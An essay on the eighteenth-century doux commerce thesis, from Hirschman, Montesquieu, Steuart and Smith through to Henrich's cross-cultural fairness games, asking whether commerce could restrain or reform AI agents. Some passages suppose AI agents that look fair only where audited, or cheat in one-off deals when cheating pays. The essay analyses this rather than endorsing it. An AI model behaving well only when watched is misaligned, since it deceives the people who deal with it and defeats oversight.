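# Does commerce make AI agents gentler? The passions, the interests and agents that already calculate

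## What did eighteenth-century writers hope commerce would do?

*Doux commerce* (*doux* is French for soft, sweet or calm) is the thesis that commerce makes people and governments gentler. It flourished in the eighteenth century, when many writers in France and Britain expected trade to tame violent passions and form milder characters. They were thinking of human beings, mostly people with hot tempers. Does any of it hold for an AI agent that calculates from the start, and whose values need not change however much it trades?

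Much of what people now know about the thesis comes from Albert Hirschman (1915–2012), a development economist who turned to the history of ideas late in his career. In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), he asked why serious writers were recommending the love of money by the middle of the eighteenth century, after Christian moralists had condemned it for more than a thousand years. Hirschman argued that their reasons were largely political, since nobody yet knew how rich industry would make Europe. These writers wanted to keep powerful men from wrecking the countries they governed, and they thought the trader's steady pursuit of profit might offer a way to do it.

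### Why preaching would not do

In the older vocabulary, a passion was a strong and often erratic drive, such as the desire for glory, revenge or power. A vengeful shopkeeper might ruin his family, but a king who craved glory could start a war over a slight and empty the treasury to fight it. Aristocrats had long admired the desire for glory, but in the seventeenth century Hobbes, Pascal and La Rochefoucauld redescribed heroic deeds as vanity or self-love. The literary historian Paul Bénichou called this the "demolition of the hero". *Après et avec Hirschman* (Skornicki and Debray, 2019) summarises Hirschman's account, in which growing trade then offered a substitute for an ideal of glory that was already in decline.

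Moralists had preached at kings for centuries, and philosophers had urged them to follow reason, with little effect. According to Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, thinkers of the period took for granted that they had to work with people as they really are, which meant people who largely ignored religious and moral precepts. Some writers looked to the state to restrain the passions by force, but that could not help when the dangerous passions belonged to the head of state.

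Another idea was to set one passion against another. Francis Bacon compared the method to hunting beast with beast, and Spinoza argued that only a stronger, opposing emotion can overcome an emotion. Bernard Mandeville, the satirist who wrote *The Fable of the Bees*, praised politicians for "the happy contrivance of playing our passions against one another". *Passions, interests, and society* (Force, 2009) traces this principle of countervailing passions to the Augustinian tradition and adds that, on this view, a passion may even check itself.

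The principle does not settle which passion should restrain the others. Ambition can restrain lust, and fear can restrain ambition, but a prince whose fear restrains his ambition is not obviously a safer neighbour. The writers needed a passion strong enough to overcome the others and mild enough that its dominance would be an improvement.

### Interest as the tame passion

They found it in interest, the steady, calculated pursuit of one's own advantage. The word came into politics through reason of state, the doctrine that a ruler should act on a calculation of what strengthens his position. The Duke of Rohan, a French Protestant general, wrote in 1638 that princes command peoples and interest commands princes. At that stage interest could cover power, reputation or anything else a person might sensibly want, as long as they pursued it by calculation. Over the following decades the meaning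 narrowed towards material gain, and people came to use this respectable word for what had long been called the sin of avarice.

Hirschman placed interest between passion and reason, the two motives that earlier thinkers had mostly worked with. Passion was powerful but destructive, while reason was sound but ineffective. Interest seemed to combine the strengths of both, because it was self-love guided by foresight, or reason backed by desire.

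Self-interest appealed to anyone worried about disorder partly because it made people predictable. "Interest will not lie" became an English maxim, meaning that an observer who knows what a man stands to gain can predict what he will do and plan around him. No one could predict in this way what a man moved by honour or resentment would do. Sir James Steuart, a Scottish political economist, even said that a wholly disinterested people would be impossible to govern.

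The love of money was also valued for its constancy. Moralists had always criticized it as insatiable. Hirschman noticed that this trait now counted in its favor, since a desire that is never satisfied also stays fixed on its object. Hume wrote that the desire for gain, unlike the love of learning, works at all times and on all persons.

Some writers also considered commerce harmless. Samuel Johnson thought that a man could hardly be more innocently employed than in getting money. This view was partly aristocratic condescension, since merchants seemed too insignificant to do much damage. It was also badly wrong about the commerce of the time. Hirschman remarked how strange the phrase "doux commerce" sounds in an age when the slave trade was at its height. Montesquieu's own history of commerce says that the discovery of America led to voyages to Africa for men to work American mines and fields.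 The traders who ran those voyages calculated carefully and kept books, but calculation by itself spares people only when sparing them is profitable.

Two Scottish-educated philosophers developed the psychology behind this hope. Francis Hutcheson, who taught at Glasgow, distinguished calm desires, which lead a person to look ahead and weigh consequences, from violent passions. In his example, a man with a calm desire for wealth will spend lavishly if a good bargain requires it, while a passionate miser grudges the expense and loses the bargain. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), added that a calm passion can also be strong. A passion's calmness depends on how little it agitates the person who has it, and its strength on how far it governs what he does. A settled habit of seeking profit may stir hardly any feeling and still decide how someone spends every working day. In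 a later essay, Hume argued that industrious occupations make the love of gain prevail over the love of pleasure on a large scale.

So money-making could be a calm passion strong enough to overpower the violent ones. In the *Treatise*, though, Hume calls the appetite for possessions insatiable and, if unchecked, destructive of society. He thinks no other motive is strong enough to restrain it, so it has to restrain itself. In his account, people see after a little reflection that they will get and keep more under stable rules of property than in a general scramble, so they accept the rules out of greed and remain as acquisitive as before.

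### Montesquieu's bill of exchange

Charles-Louis de Montesquieu, a French magistrate and political philosopher, expressed the best-known version of this hope in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He makes his argument about rulers through history, in a chapter on how commerce broke through the barbarism of Europe.

Montesquieu's account starts in the Middle Ages, when churchmen condemned lending at interest. Respectable people therefore avoided finance, and trade passed to the Jews, whom Christian society despised. Princes then robbed them. King John of England imprisoned Jews to get their money, and one man had a tooth pulled each day for seven days before he paid ten thousand silver marks on the eighth. Such violence was profitable because the wealth was where princes could seize it.

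Merchants then began to use the bill of exchange, a written order from a merchant in one city telling a correspondent in another to pay a certain sum to a certain person. A trader who held such bills had his fortune in claims on people abroad. He could move it without carting silver and without the prince noticing. Montesquieu concluded that commerce could now elude violence. A prince who seized what he could find would get little, and he would frighten away the rest along with the trade that had produced it.

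Rulers therefore had to govern more prudently than they would have chosen to. Bold strokes of authority that earlier advisers had admired turned out to be blunders, and experience showed that only good government brings prosperity. Montesquieu wrote that we are beginning to be cured of Machiavellism. He also argued that once bankers could compare all the currencies of Europe, a king who secretly debased his coinage deceived nobody for long.

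Hirschman took the motto of his book from the end of the chapter. In the French, which Skornicki and Debray quote, people are fortunate to be in a situation where their passions prompt them to be wicked but they have an interest in not being so. An old English translation makes the stronger claim that it is in people's interest "to be humane and virtuous". The difference matters because a prince who leaves the bankers alone only to keep them from moving to Amsterdam has an interest in not plundering them but has acquired none in virtue, and he may want to plunder them as much as ever.

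Céline Spector, who wrote the article on commerce in a dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, reads the passage the same way. In her reading, historical circumstances produce moderation without acting directly on the prince's passions and without any moral intention. She also quotes a private note from the 1730s in which Montesquieu says that merchants are more independent because their goods are harder for the sovereign to reach.

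Some of the history is false. *Between Usury and the "Spirit of Commerce"* (Trivellato, 2016) shows that neither the Jews nor any other single group invented bills of exchange, which developed gradually in the late Middle Ages. The story of a Jewish invention probably first reached print in 1647, in a commentary on maritime law by Estienne Cleirac, a Bordeaux lawyer who told it with open hostility to Jews. A popular merchants' manual of 1675 spread it further, and by Montesquieu's day it was widely believed. His argument can still hold, since it rests on what the bills did, not on who invented them. A more serious difficulty is that, as Trivellato also notes, the French state used bills of exchange to receive part of its revenue and finance its wars, so they helped the king as well as the merchants trying to keep their wealth from him.

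Montesquieu thought commerce might keep a moderate state from sliding into despotism, but he did not think it could turn a despotism into something else. The mechanism works only where wealth can already leave the country. He believed Russia wanted to give up its despotism but could not, because trade needs free dealing in foreign exchange, which contradicted all of Russia's laws.

### Steuart's watch

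Steuart reached a similar conclusion in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Oeconomy* (1767) by considering how an economy fits together. He observed that princes had encouraged trade because they wanted to be rich and formidable to their neighbours, and had built an economy that they could not handle roughly. He compared the older kind of state, with Sparta as his model, to a wedge, which is simple and solid, and a modern economy to a watch, which does far more but is ruined by a careless hand.

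Steuart called the complicated system of a commercial economy the most effectual bridle ever invented against the folly of despotism. If a king suddenly doubled a tax, or cancelled his debts to pay for a campaign, the damage in a Spartan economy of farms and soldiers would be local. In a commercial economy, merchants who relied on those debts could not pay their suppliers, workshops would close, and the next year's revenue would fall. The laws of his own economy therefore constrain the king, and each time he breaks them he runs into new difficulties.

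Hirschman pointed out that Steuart's comparison of the economy to a watch can also justify intervention. Watches keep going wrong, and Steuart, who did not believe in leaving markets to themselves, wanted a skilled statesman at hand to repair the economy. The comparison rules out only clumsy intervention, and rulers are unlikely to consider their own intervention clumsy. Adam Ferguson and Alexis de Tocqueville later saw the economy's delicacy as a reason to fear for liberty.

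Hirschman treated the two arguments as a single doctrine. Force summarizes it as the claim that self-interest would restrain rulers who would otherwise give in to their passions and govern tyrannically. Force also points out that Adam Smith, who defended commerce on many other grounds, did not take up the doctrine and seems to erase the distinction between passions and interests on which it depends.

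Montesquieu and Steuart mainly describe deterrence. For Montesquieu, the penalty for misconduct is the flight of wealth; for Steuart, it is the breakdown of the economy that funds the treasury. In both cases, commerce makes misconduct more damaging to the ruler, so he behaves better even though his desires haven't changed. This report calls that restraint by interest. It works only if misconduct really harms the ruler, he can see the harm, and he minds it more than he enjoys the misconduct. A king who loves glory enough will not meet the third condition, which is why the writers cared so much about whether interest could be a strong passion as well as a calm one. Hirschman admired the doctrine but thought it partly wrong. One of his complaints, which Skornicki and Debray collect, was that it reduced the great variety of human motives to a single one.

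### The further promise of gentle manners

Montesquieu promised more than deterrence, as the phrase "doux commerce" suggests. He opens Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws*, on the nature of commerce, by claiming that places with gentle manners nearly always have trade, and that trading places nearly always have gentle manners. That is only a correlation, but a few lines later he makes a causal claim, that commerce "polishes and softens" barbarian morals. This is a claim about the character of ordinary people. If trade does change their values or dispositions, the effect is character formation, and it should last even when nobody can punish them.

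Spector finds two explanations in Montesquieu for how commerce would make people gentler. The first is that merchants and sailors spread knowledge of foreign customs everywhere, and comparing those customs with their own gradually rid people of the prejudices that had made them savage. The word "commerce" suited this explanation because in the French of the time it meant conversation and social contact as well as buying and selling. The second explanation concerns habits of mind. War accustoms people to think that one side's gain is the other's loss, but a negotiation succeeds only if each party takes some account of what the other wants. A person who spends his life negotiating may come to see strangers differently.

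The second answer easily turns back into deterrence. Montesquieu says that two nations that trade incline towards peace because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Such mutual need can keep the peace even between parties who loathe each other. He was less optimistic about the effect of commerce on individuals. He wrote that the spirit of commerce gives people a sense of exact justice, which is opposed to robbery but also to the generosity that sometimes leads people to set aside their own interests. He agreed with Plato that commerce corrupts pure morals, even as it softens barbarous ones. He also observed that England, his favourite example of a trading nation, was so jealous of its commerce that it seemed to negotiate only with enemies.

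Later writers repeated the promise more often than they explained it. The Scottish historian William Robertson copied Montesquieu's sentence almost word for word in 1769, Condorcet followed him closely in the 1790s, and Thomas Paine credited commerce with the power to "cordialise mankind". Hirschman looked for the mechanism but reported finding very little about it in the literature of the period, perhaps because it seemed obvious. Skornicki and Debray go further and treat doux commerce as primarily a commonplace, which educated people could use in an argument without having to defend it.

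The fullest account Hirschman could find of commerce's effect on character was in a handbook for merchants by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704 and reissued for about eighty years. Ricard says that commerce makes a proud man flexible and willing to serve. It teaches him to deliberate, to be honest, and to be reserved in what he says and does. He avoids vice because he senses that he must be wise and honest to succeed. Ricard then qualifies this, saying that the man at least looks decent and serious, since he would not dare to damage his credit by making a spectacle of himself.

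That hedge weakens the claim considerably. In the first half of the passage the merchant has become honest, but in the second he may be unchanged except that he has a reputation to protect. Hirschman comments mildly that a bit of hypocrisy may have to be accepted as part of the bargain. The difference hardly mattered for Ricard's purposes, because the customers got their goods either way, but it matters when the merchant meets a stranger whom he will never see again and whose complaints nobody will hear.

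Hirschman said that his 1977 book had dwelt much more on the restraint of rulers than on the character of citizens. That emphasis fits the sources. Montesquieu and Steuart, the two main authors, worked out the argument about rulers in some detail, with a mechanism that readers can test against cases. The claim about character appears only in a handful of confident sentences and in a hedged version in a merchants' manual.

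### AI agents, their weights and their context

Ricard's ambiguity is unusually clear in a modern AI agent. At the agent's core is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of stored numbers. Training adjusts them a little at a time, first on enormous quantities of writing and then on examples of the conduct its developers want. To make an agent, engineers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment, and give it a task. The model reads the situation and picks an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text before picking the next action.

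A model's context is all the text in front of it at a given moment. For an agent that buys supplies for a hotel, this might include the manager's instructions, the latest price lists and a record of which suppliers delivered late. Context can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. If the record includes a warning that the marketplace expels buyers who cancel orders, the agent may stop cancelling them, even though its weights haven't changed. If the warning is later removed, the agent may go back to cancelling at the next order.

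Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training that changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in dealings where the context never mentions cancelled orders. Twenty years of trading will change a merchant's brain, but an agent can close a million sales without any change to its weights unless somebody decides to train it on those sales.

An agent's values are what it ultimately aims at or cares about, as distinct from how it behaves under given incentives. The word need not imply that the agent feels anything. Values also don't correspond neatly to a model's weights. Fine-tuning might give a model a settled aim of dealing fairly, or it might only teach the model to look fair in the situations the training covered, and nobody can yet tell which just by inspecting the weights.

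The limiting case is a calculating agent, which chooses whatever it estimates will best serve its goals, with no passion overriding the choice. Hutcheson's calm trader comes close to it. Such an agent has no craving for glory that interest must overpower, so the part of the old argument that sets interest against passion does not apply to it. Incentives can still affect what it does. Suppose a hotel's supplier undercharges the hotel by mistake, and the hotel's agent points out the error. The agent may have done so because the marketplace audits its accounts or because it aims to deal fairly, and its email to the supplier would be the same in both cases.

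## Which parts of the argument need a character that can change?

Suppose customers at a cloth stall in a growing port stop getting short measure. The dealer may have noticed that the customers he cheats go elsewhere, in which case commerce has restrained him through his interest without changing his character. Or years of dealing with customers may have changed him, so that he would now be ashamed of the trick. Or he may have gone bankrupt and a more honest man taken over the stall. In that case commerce works by selection. It changes which traders stay in business and which ones others copy, so the population changes even if no individual does.

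Eighteenth-century writers rarely separated these mechanisms, but each requires a different kind of agent. Each also leads to a different prediction about how an agent will behave in a one-off test, an anonymous deal that will never be repeated. Such a test shows whether the agent still behaves well when doing so no longer benefits it.

| Mechanism | What changes | What it requires of the agent | Prediction in a one-off test |
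|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint by interest | What misconduct costs | Enough foresight to see the cost, and enough self-command to act on it | The agent cheats if cheating pays |
| Character formation | The agent's own values or dispositions | Values that the experience of trade can alter | The agent still deals fairly, at least more often than before |
| Selection | Which agents are in the market | Lasting differences between agents | It depends on which trait the market rewarded |

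Suppose a stranger leaving town overpays a dealer by a shilling, and nobody will ever find out. If only interest restrains the dealer, he keeps the shilling, because this time he doesn't risk losing customers. If trade has changed his character, he may well give it back. Under selection, the outcome depends largely on what customers could observe. If they abandoned only the dealers they caught cheating, the remaining dealers will include careful cheats, who would keep the shilling, as well as honest men.

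The test alone cannot distinguish formation from selection. If 40 of a town's 100 dealers would return the coin today, and 70 of 100 would ten years later, after trade has grown, thirty dealers may have become more honest, or thirty dishonest ones may have failed and made room for honest newcomers. To find out which happened, someone would have to test the same dealers twice. A dealer who returns coins all day may also return this one out of habit, without considering that nobody is watching. If his honesty is only habit, it should fade once he has met enough strangers he could safely have cheated.

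Ricard's merchant would pass the test if he has become honest, but might fail it if he only looks honest. In the passage that Hirschman translated, the merchant behaves decently to avoid an adverse judgement from "present and future acquaintances", and the stranger at the docks is neither a present acquaintance nor a future one.

### Smith on the honest Dutch

Adam Smith was much clearer than Ricard about why merchants keep their word. His lectures on jurisprudence at Glasgow in the early 1760s survive in students' notes, and the part in AdamSmithWorks' *Of Police* ends with the influence of commerce on manners. He says there that the Dutch are the most commercial people in Europe and the most faithful to their word, with the English well behind them and the Scots behind the English. People in the remote parts of the country, he adds, are less reliable than people in the trading parts.

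Smith denies that national character has anything to do with how reliably people keep agreements. He sees no natural reason why a Scot should not be as punctual in performing them as a Dutchman. He says self-interest is as deeply implanted in one nation as in another, and the difference lies in how often people deal. Someone who makes perhaps twenty contracts in a day cannot gain as much by cheating his neighbours as he would lose by merely appearing to cheat. People who seldom deal with one another are somewhat disposed to cheat, because they gain more from a smart trick than they lose by it. When Smith writes that a dealer "is afraid of losing his character", he means his reputation. A modern reader could easily take the phrase as a claim about the dealer's moral nature, which is close to the opposite of Smith's argument.

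Smith says that ambassadors take pride in every small advantage they can win by trickery. Nations negotiate only two or three times in a century, so they can gain more from one successful fraud than from a good reputation. France had had a bad reputation in Britain since the reign of Louis XIV, and Smith thinks it had never hurt French interests at all. If states had to negotiate once or twice a day, as merchants do, he expects they would become more scrupulous.

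In this comparison Smith holds human nature constant, varies only how often people deal with each other, and predicts that those who deal more often will be more honest. Powers that negotiate a treaty twice in a century are not anonymous to each other, but their dealings are about as close to one-off as diplomacy gets, and Smith expects their negotiators to be dishonest.

Smith's evidence is thin. His ranking of nations rests on general impressions, and Dutch honesty might be due as much to Dutch courts. He himself mentions, a few pages earlier, that the law originally gave redress only for contracts concluded on the spot. Still, the mechanism he has in mind is clear, and he even uses it to explain conduct that looks generous. A prudent dealer, he says, would sooner lose something he has a right to than give any ground for suspicion. Someone who saw only that dealer's regular business might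 think him unusually scrupulous.

### Did Smith leave room for character?

Smith adds that when most people in a country are merchants, they always bring probity and punctuality "into fashion". This is the best evidence in the passage for reading Smith as saying that commerce changes people, since a fashion also spreads to people who have no direct reason to follow it. A country gentleman who makes two contracts a year might keep them punctually because everyone he respects does.

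The phrase is weak evidence, though. It comes from a student's notes, and people can drop a fashion as easily as they take it up. Just before it, Smith remarks that sharp practice is "odious as it is rare". If cheating is more hateful where it is uncommon, a cheat loses more in a nation of merchants than elsewhere, and the gentleman has an ordinary interest in being punctual after all. He may also be imitating successful people. His character has changed only if he would keep his word to a stranger when no one would find out, and Smith never says that he would.

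Smith believed that work shapes people. In the same lectures he claims that a philosopher and a porter hardly differ in the first four or five years of their lives, and that their occupations then make them different. In *How the Commerce of the Towns Contributed to the Improvement*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he compares a merchant who buys land with a gentleman who inherits it. The merchant is used to seeing his money go out and come back with a profit, while the gentleman seldom expects to see his money again once he has parted with it. Smith says that these habits affect their "temper and disposition" in every sort of business, so that the merchant invests boldly and the gentleman timidly. He adds that trade teaches a merchant order, economy and attention.

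That counts as character formation, since the merchant keeps his habits when he takes up farming. But boldness, order, economy and attention help a man pursue his own projects, even if he is a swindler, and none of them would lead him to return the stranger's shilling.

Some of the other changes that Smith attributes to commerce are plainly for the worse. A worker who spends his life making one seventeenth of a pin has few ideas beyond it. In Birmingham a boy of six or seven can earn threepence, so his parents send him to work instead of school, and when he grows up his only amusements are drink and riot. Commerce also "sinks the courage of mankind". Smith's example is the rebellion of 1745, when four or five thousand badly armed Highlanders occupied the improved parts of Scotland and the inhabitants didn't resist. Such timidity wouldn't necessarily stop people from cheating their customers.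 Montesquieu hoped that trade would soften people, and Smith agrees here that it does, but he counts the softness as a loss.

In one remark in the lectures, Smith does connect commerce with honesty through something like character. He says that nothing corrupts people so much as dependency, and that independence makes them more honest. He observes that Glasgow, where almost nobody keeps more than one servant, has fewer capital crimes than Edinburgh, and that Paris, where the nobility keep many servants, has far more murders than London. But he explains this mostly by incentives. He says that servants dismissed by a nobleman can live only by robbery, while nobody who can earn a better living honestly would be mad enough to risk highway robbery.

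*Adam Smith on Morality and Self-Interest* points out that Smith considered people fundamentally social, eager for the approval of others and ready to help those dear to them. Modern readers are right to object to the idea that he reduced every motive to self-interest. He also counted prudence, the proper care of one's own affairs, among the virtues, and he trusted markets to teach it but not to replace it. Hess (2016), in *Passions, doux commerce, interest properly understood*, goes further and reads Smith as expecting people to learn through emulation, a mild form of competitiveness, until concern for the common good increasingly replaced private interest. Hess adds that this learning needs the protection of families, schools, law and the state, because economic activity alone cannot supply what it depends on.

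So even on Hess's reading, trade only partly forms people's character. Smith accepted that people acquire a conscience and that commerce alters minds, but he did not claim that commerce gives people a conscience about strangers. He attributes honest dealing to self-interest.

### Steuart's princes are councils

In *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Economy*, Steuart limits his argument about rulers. He explains that by princes he means their councils, and that his principles concern "the cool administration of their government". He leaves the task of guarding against the passions, vices and weaknesses of princes as men to another branch of politics.

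Steuart makes this disclaimer immediately after claiming that a commercial economy binds its sovereign. The two statements are consistent if the economy binds a council that reads the accounts and wants the treasury full. It would do less to restrain a king in a rage. Steuart seems to promise more when he calls the economy a bridle against the folly of despotism. Perhaps by folly he meant miscalculation, which painful experience can correct. On that reading, his argument assumes that the ruler already calculates and gives no reason to think commerce would make him do so.

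The chapter also contains some of the clearest examples of selection in the literature. Steuart observes that princes who had encouraged trade came to depend on people who could raise money, and these "money gatherers" became more useful to them than the great lords. Princes also began to prefer men who knew how to establish public credit and collect taxes over the wisest and most learned counsellors. Government became milder and more regular without any great lord having to become gentler, because different people now influenced the prince. Something similar happened in Venice and Genoa when they opened their senates to wealthy citizens.

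Princes chose the new men for their skill with money, and these men also happened to be mild. A prince who could raise money better by terror would have promoted different people. Selection therefore makes government gentler only when the useful trait happens to go with gentleness.

Steuart also describes a change that concerns power. A rich and spirited people hold the fund from which the prince draws his wealth, and they can throw off his authority if they want to badly enough. A prince who knows this has another reason to be careful.

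### The lords and the diamond buckles

As Force noted, Smith did not take up the argument of Montesquieu and Steuart. He had his own account, in which commerce tamed powerful men through a passion, and he considered this taming by far the most important effect of commerce.

Before trade reached the countryside, Smith says, a great landowner had nothing to exchange his estate's surplus for, so he could only feed people with it. If it was enough for a thousand men, he kept that many, and they obeyed him for the same reason soldiers obey the prince who pays them. Kings could not control such a lord. As late as 1745, Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland gentleman whose rent never exceeded five hundred pounds a year, led eight hundred of his own people into the rebellion.

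Foreign trade and manufactures then gave the lords something to buy that they did not have to share. A lord might spend on a pair of diamond buckles what had maintained a thousand men for a year, and so give up his authority over them. He dismissed his retainers and sought higher rents, which his tenants agreed to pay only in return for leases long enough to recover what they spent on improving the land. A tenant with a long lease no longer had to follow his landlord into battle. The lord's money still supported many craftsmen, but each had hundreds of other customers and owed him no obedience. In the Europe of Smith's day, a man with ten thousand pounds a year, twenty times Lochiel's rent, could command perhaps ten footmen.

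Commerce took away these lords' means of violence without deterring them from it or improving them. Smith says they acted from "the most childish, the meanest, and the most sordid of all vanities", while the merchants who sold them buckles merely wanted to make money. Neither group foresaw the result. The lords' vanity led them to act against their interest, at least in the Duke of Rohan's older sense of the word, which included power. In Smith's history, then, the public gained because a passion overcame interest, the opposite of what the writers Hirschman studied had hoped for.

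A calculating lord would have considered what a thousand men were worth before he bought the buckles. Power helps with almost any goal, so he would have given it up only for something that served his goals better. He might still have lost it by accident, because he gave up only a few retainers with each purchase. A lord who calculated well from one year to the next, but no further ahead, could also have ended up with ten footmen. So Smith's mechanism works only if the lord is vain or short-sighted, and an agent that was neither would keep its retainers.

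### What is left for an agent that calculates already

Smith and Steuart wrote about human beings, as do their modern commentators, so applying these arguments to AI agents is an inference. In a comparable attempt, *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) makes a case for applying Hobbes's moral psychology to AI systems that learn to act in groups.

The argument that interest restrains behavior needs the least change to apply to AI agents. Smith's dealer, who makes twenty contracts a day, and Steuart's council already count as calculating agents in this argument, which doesn't depend on commerce taming their passions. An agent that never acts in anger may even respond to penalties more dependably than a proud king, provided that it estimates them correctly and they affect something it wants. By the same reasoning, it will cheat in a one-off test whenever cheating serves its goals.

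A calculating agent need not be selfish, however. If fair dealing is among its goals, it will return the shilling, and it would have done so before it entered a market. Passing the test therefore does not show that commerce formed the agent's character. To show that, someone would need to know how the agent behaved before it began to trade.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace where any restraint is meant to arise without character. Every trader runs on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, and is told that it has no loyalty to the others, no obligation to cooperate, and no goal except its own total utility. The agents talk, propose trades, and then accept, reject or defect, and each remembers what happened. Because the agents are otherwise alike, the researchers can attribute differences between markets to the rules they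 impose. They also infer that any cooperation must reflect strategic calculation. That goes a little too far, because an instruction does not change the model's weights, and training may have left habits of fair dealing that a few sentences do not remove. But the design essentially follows Smith's argument about the Dutch by varying the traders' circumstances while keeping the traders the same.

By contrast, commerce has no passions to tame in an AI agent that calculates from the start. Ricard wrote that through commerce interest supersedes the moral and physical passions, but such an agent already calculates the way his merchant does after years in trade.

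Formation in the fuller sense, in which the agent comes to care about fair dealing for its own sake, requires values that trade can change. The economist Deirdre McCloskey has defended a modern version of the claim that commerce forms character in this way. *Reciprocity as the foundation of Financial Economics* (2013) reports her view that commerce teaches ethics mainly by promoting conversation among equals and exchange between strangers. A person can hardly avoid learning something from thousands of conversations, but a language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from them except what someone puts back into its context.

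Trade can also corrupt an agent that is able to learn from it. Hirschman contrasted the hope of doux commerce with the later view that markets destroy the morals they depend on. Fred Hirsch, an economist who restated that view in 1976, thought that market societies rely on truthfulness, trust and restraint inherited from earlier societies, and that the constant pursuit of individual advantage erodes these virtues. Hirsch and Montesquieu disagree about whether commerce improves or corrupts people, but both assume that it can change what people care about. If trade cannot change an agent's values, it can neither improve nor corrupt them.

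Some AI agents do learn from rewards, and for them restraint and formation are harder to tell apart. The agents in *Escaping the State of Nature* use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and revises the estimate after every reward. One of the paper's Hobbesian devices is a sovereign that adjusts the rewards so that cooperation brings more. While the sovereign is in place, the agents' cooperation is restraint by interest. If the sovereign disappeared, an agent would keep cooperating until new rewards had revised its estimates. An observer who tested it only once during that time could easily mistake an outdated estimate for a change in its values.

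## What did Henrich's fieldwork find about markets and fairness?

Smith relied on general impressions when he ranked the Dutch, the English and the Scots by how well they kept their word. Since the 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of fieldworkers have measured something similar in experiments with cash, among people who buy anywhere from none to all of their food. The experiments resemble the case of the stranger's shilling because the players deal only once, never learn whom they are dealing with, and keep the money.

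### Three games with a stranger

The dictator game is the simplest of the three games the team used most. One player receives $100 and decides how much to keep and how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder, who can accept or refuse. If the proposer offers $10 out of $100 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $90. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who only wants money will accept $10, or even $1, so a proposer who expects such a responder has no reason to offer more.

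The third-party punishment game adds an outsider to the dictator game. She starts with $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from the first player. If the first player gives away only $10 of his $100 and she punishes him, the three leave with $60, $10 and $40. If she doesn't punish him, they leave with $90, $10 and $50, so punishing him costs her $10 and earns her nothing.

Each game is designed as a one-off, so that generosity cannot bring a later reward. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) argue that players who cannot tell whether they face a cousin or a chief fall back on their local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. A norm here is a standard of conduct that people in a group expect of one another and often come to value for its own sake.

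Only the dictator game removes the incentive to be generous altogether. In the ultimatum game, a proposer may offer a lot because she fears rejection. Suppose she is dividing $100. If she is sure that the responder will accept $40, she will keep $60. If he would accept $10 only two times in three, offering $10 also earns her $60 on average, but with more risk. A selfish proposer might therefore offer $40, and an observer could easily mistake her caution for fairness.

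### The fifteen societies

Ensminger and Henrich recount how the project began in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*. In 1995 Henrich, then a graduate student at UCLA, tried the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. He and his teacher Robert Boyd expected them to play like people in industrialised countries, where proposers almost everywhere offered 40 to 50% on average. The Machiguenga offered much less and rejected almost no offers. Henrich worried that he had botched the procedure, so he repeated it with UCLA graduate students and a stake of $160. All but one split the money equally.

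Twelve fieldworkers then took the ultimatum game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, where 564 pairs played for at least a day's wage. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports mean offers from about a quarter of the stake to 58%. Offers of the smallest possible amount were uncommon in every society.

The Machiguenga made some of the lowest offers, with a mean of 26% and a most common offer of 15%. More than three quarters of their offers were below 30%, and responders rejected only one. They live in largely self-sufficient families and until recently did not use personal names, presumably because they seldom had to talk about anyone outside the family.

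The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, made the highest offers. Nearly two thirds of them offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more. When a crew there lands a whale, a designated person divides it into set shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sail maker and others. The Aché of Paraguay offered 48% on average and rejected none of 51 offers. Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, so as not to seem boastful.

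To explain the differences, the team ranked the societies on several scales. The fieldworkers stood in a line and changed places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order. One scale measured how much people's livelihood depended on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. Another, called aggregate market integration, averaged a society's ranks for market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. Together these two scales accounted for 47% of the variation between societies in mean offers, and their effects were about equal.

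Market integration is only part of this result. The Machiguenga and the Aché had almost the same score for it, 4.5 and 5, yet the Aché offered nearly twice as much. They differed in everyday cooperation, where the Machiguenga scored 1 and the Aché 6. Fair offers seem to go with hunting together and sharing the meat as much as with buying and selling.

Caution might also explain part of the generosity. The researchers estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most, given how responders in their own society behaved. Wherever they could make this estimate, the average offer was higher, though in about half of these societies the gap was too small to be sure of. Ordinary risk aversion could explain the gap only under absurd assumptions. But Henrich and colleagues concede that proposers might have overestimated the chance of rejection and offered just enough to be safe, as a cautious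 dealer with no interest in fairness would.

### The second round

Ensminger and Henrich admit that the first round had no strict common procedure, which they call a mistake in hindsight, and that it measured market integration subjectively. The second round, published in 2010, was much more rigorous. It covered 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new to the project, and used all three games in most places. The stake was a day's local wage, $50 in rural Missouri and around $2 in many of the poorer places. Everyone had to pass a test of the rules before playing.

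This time the researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought, as opposed to growing, hunting or fishing them, and averaged it over each community. The share ran from zero among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, to 100% in Accra and Missouri. Some of the populations show both the pattern and its exceptions:

| Population | Calories bought | Mean dictator offer |
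|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 0% | 26% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 1% | 41% |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 7% | 26% |
| Yasawa Island, Fiji | 21% | 35% |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 43% | 35% |
| Orma, Kenya | 72% | 42% |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | 82% | 47% |
| Accra, Ghana | 100% | 42% |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 100% | 47% |

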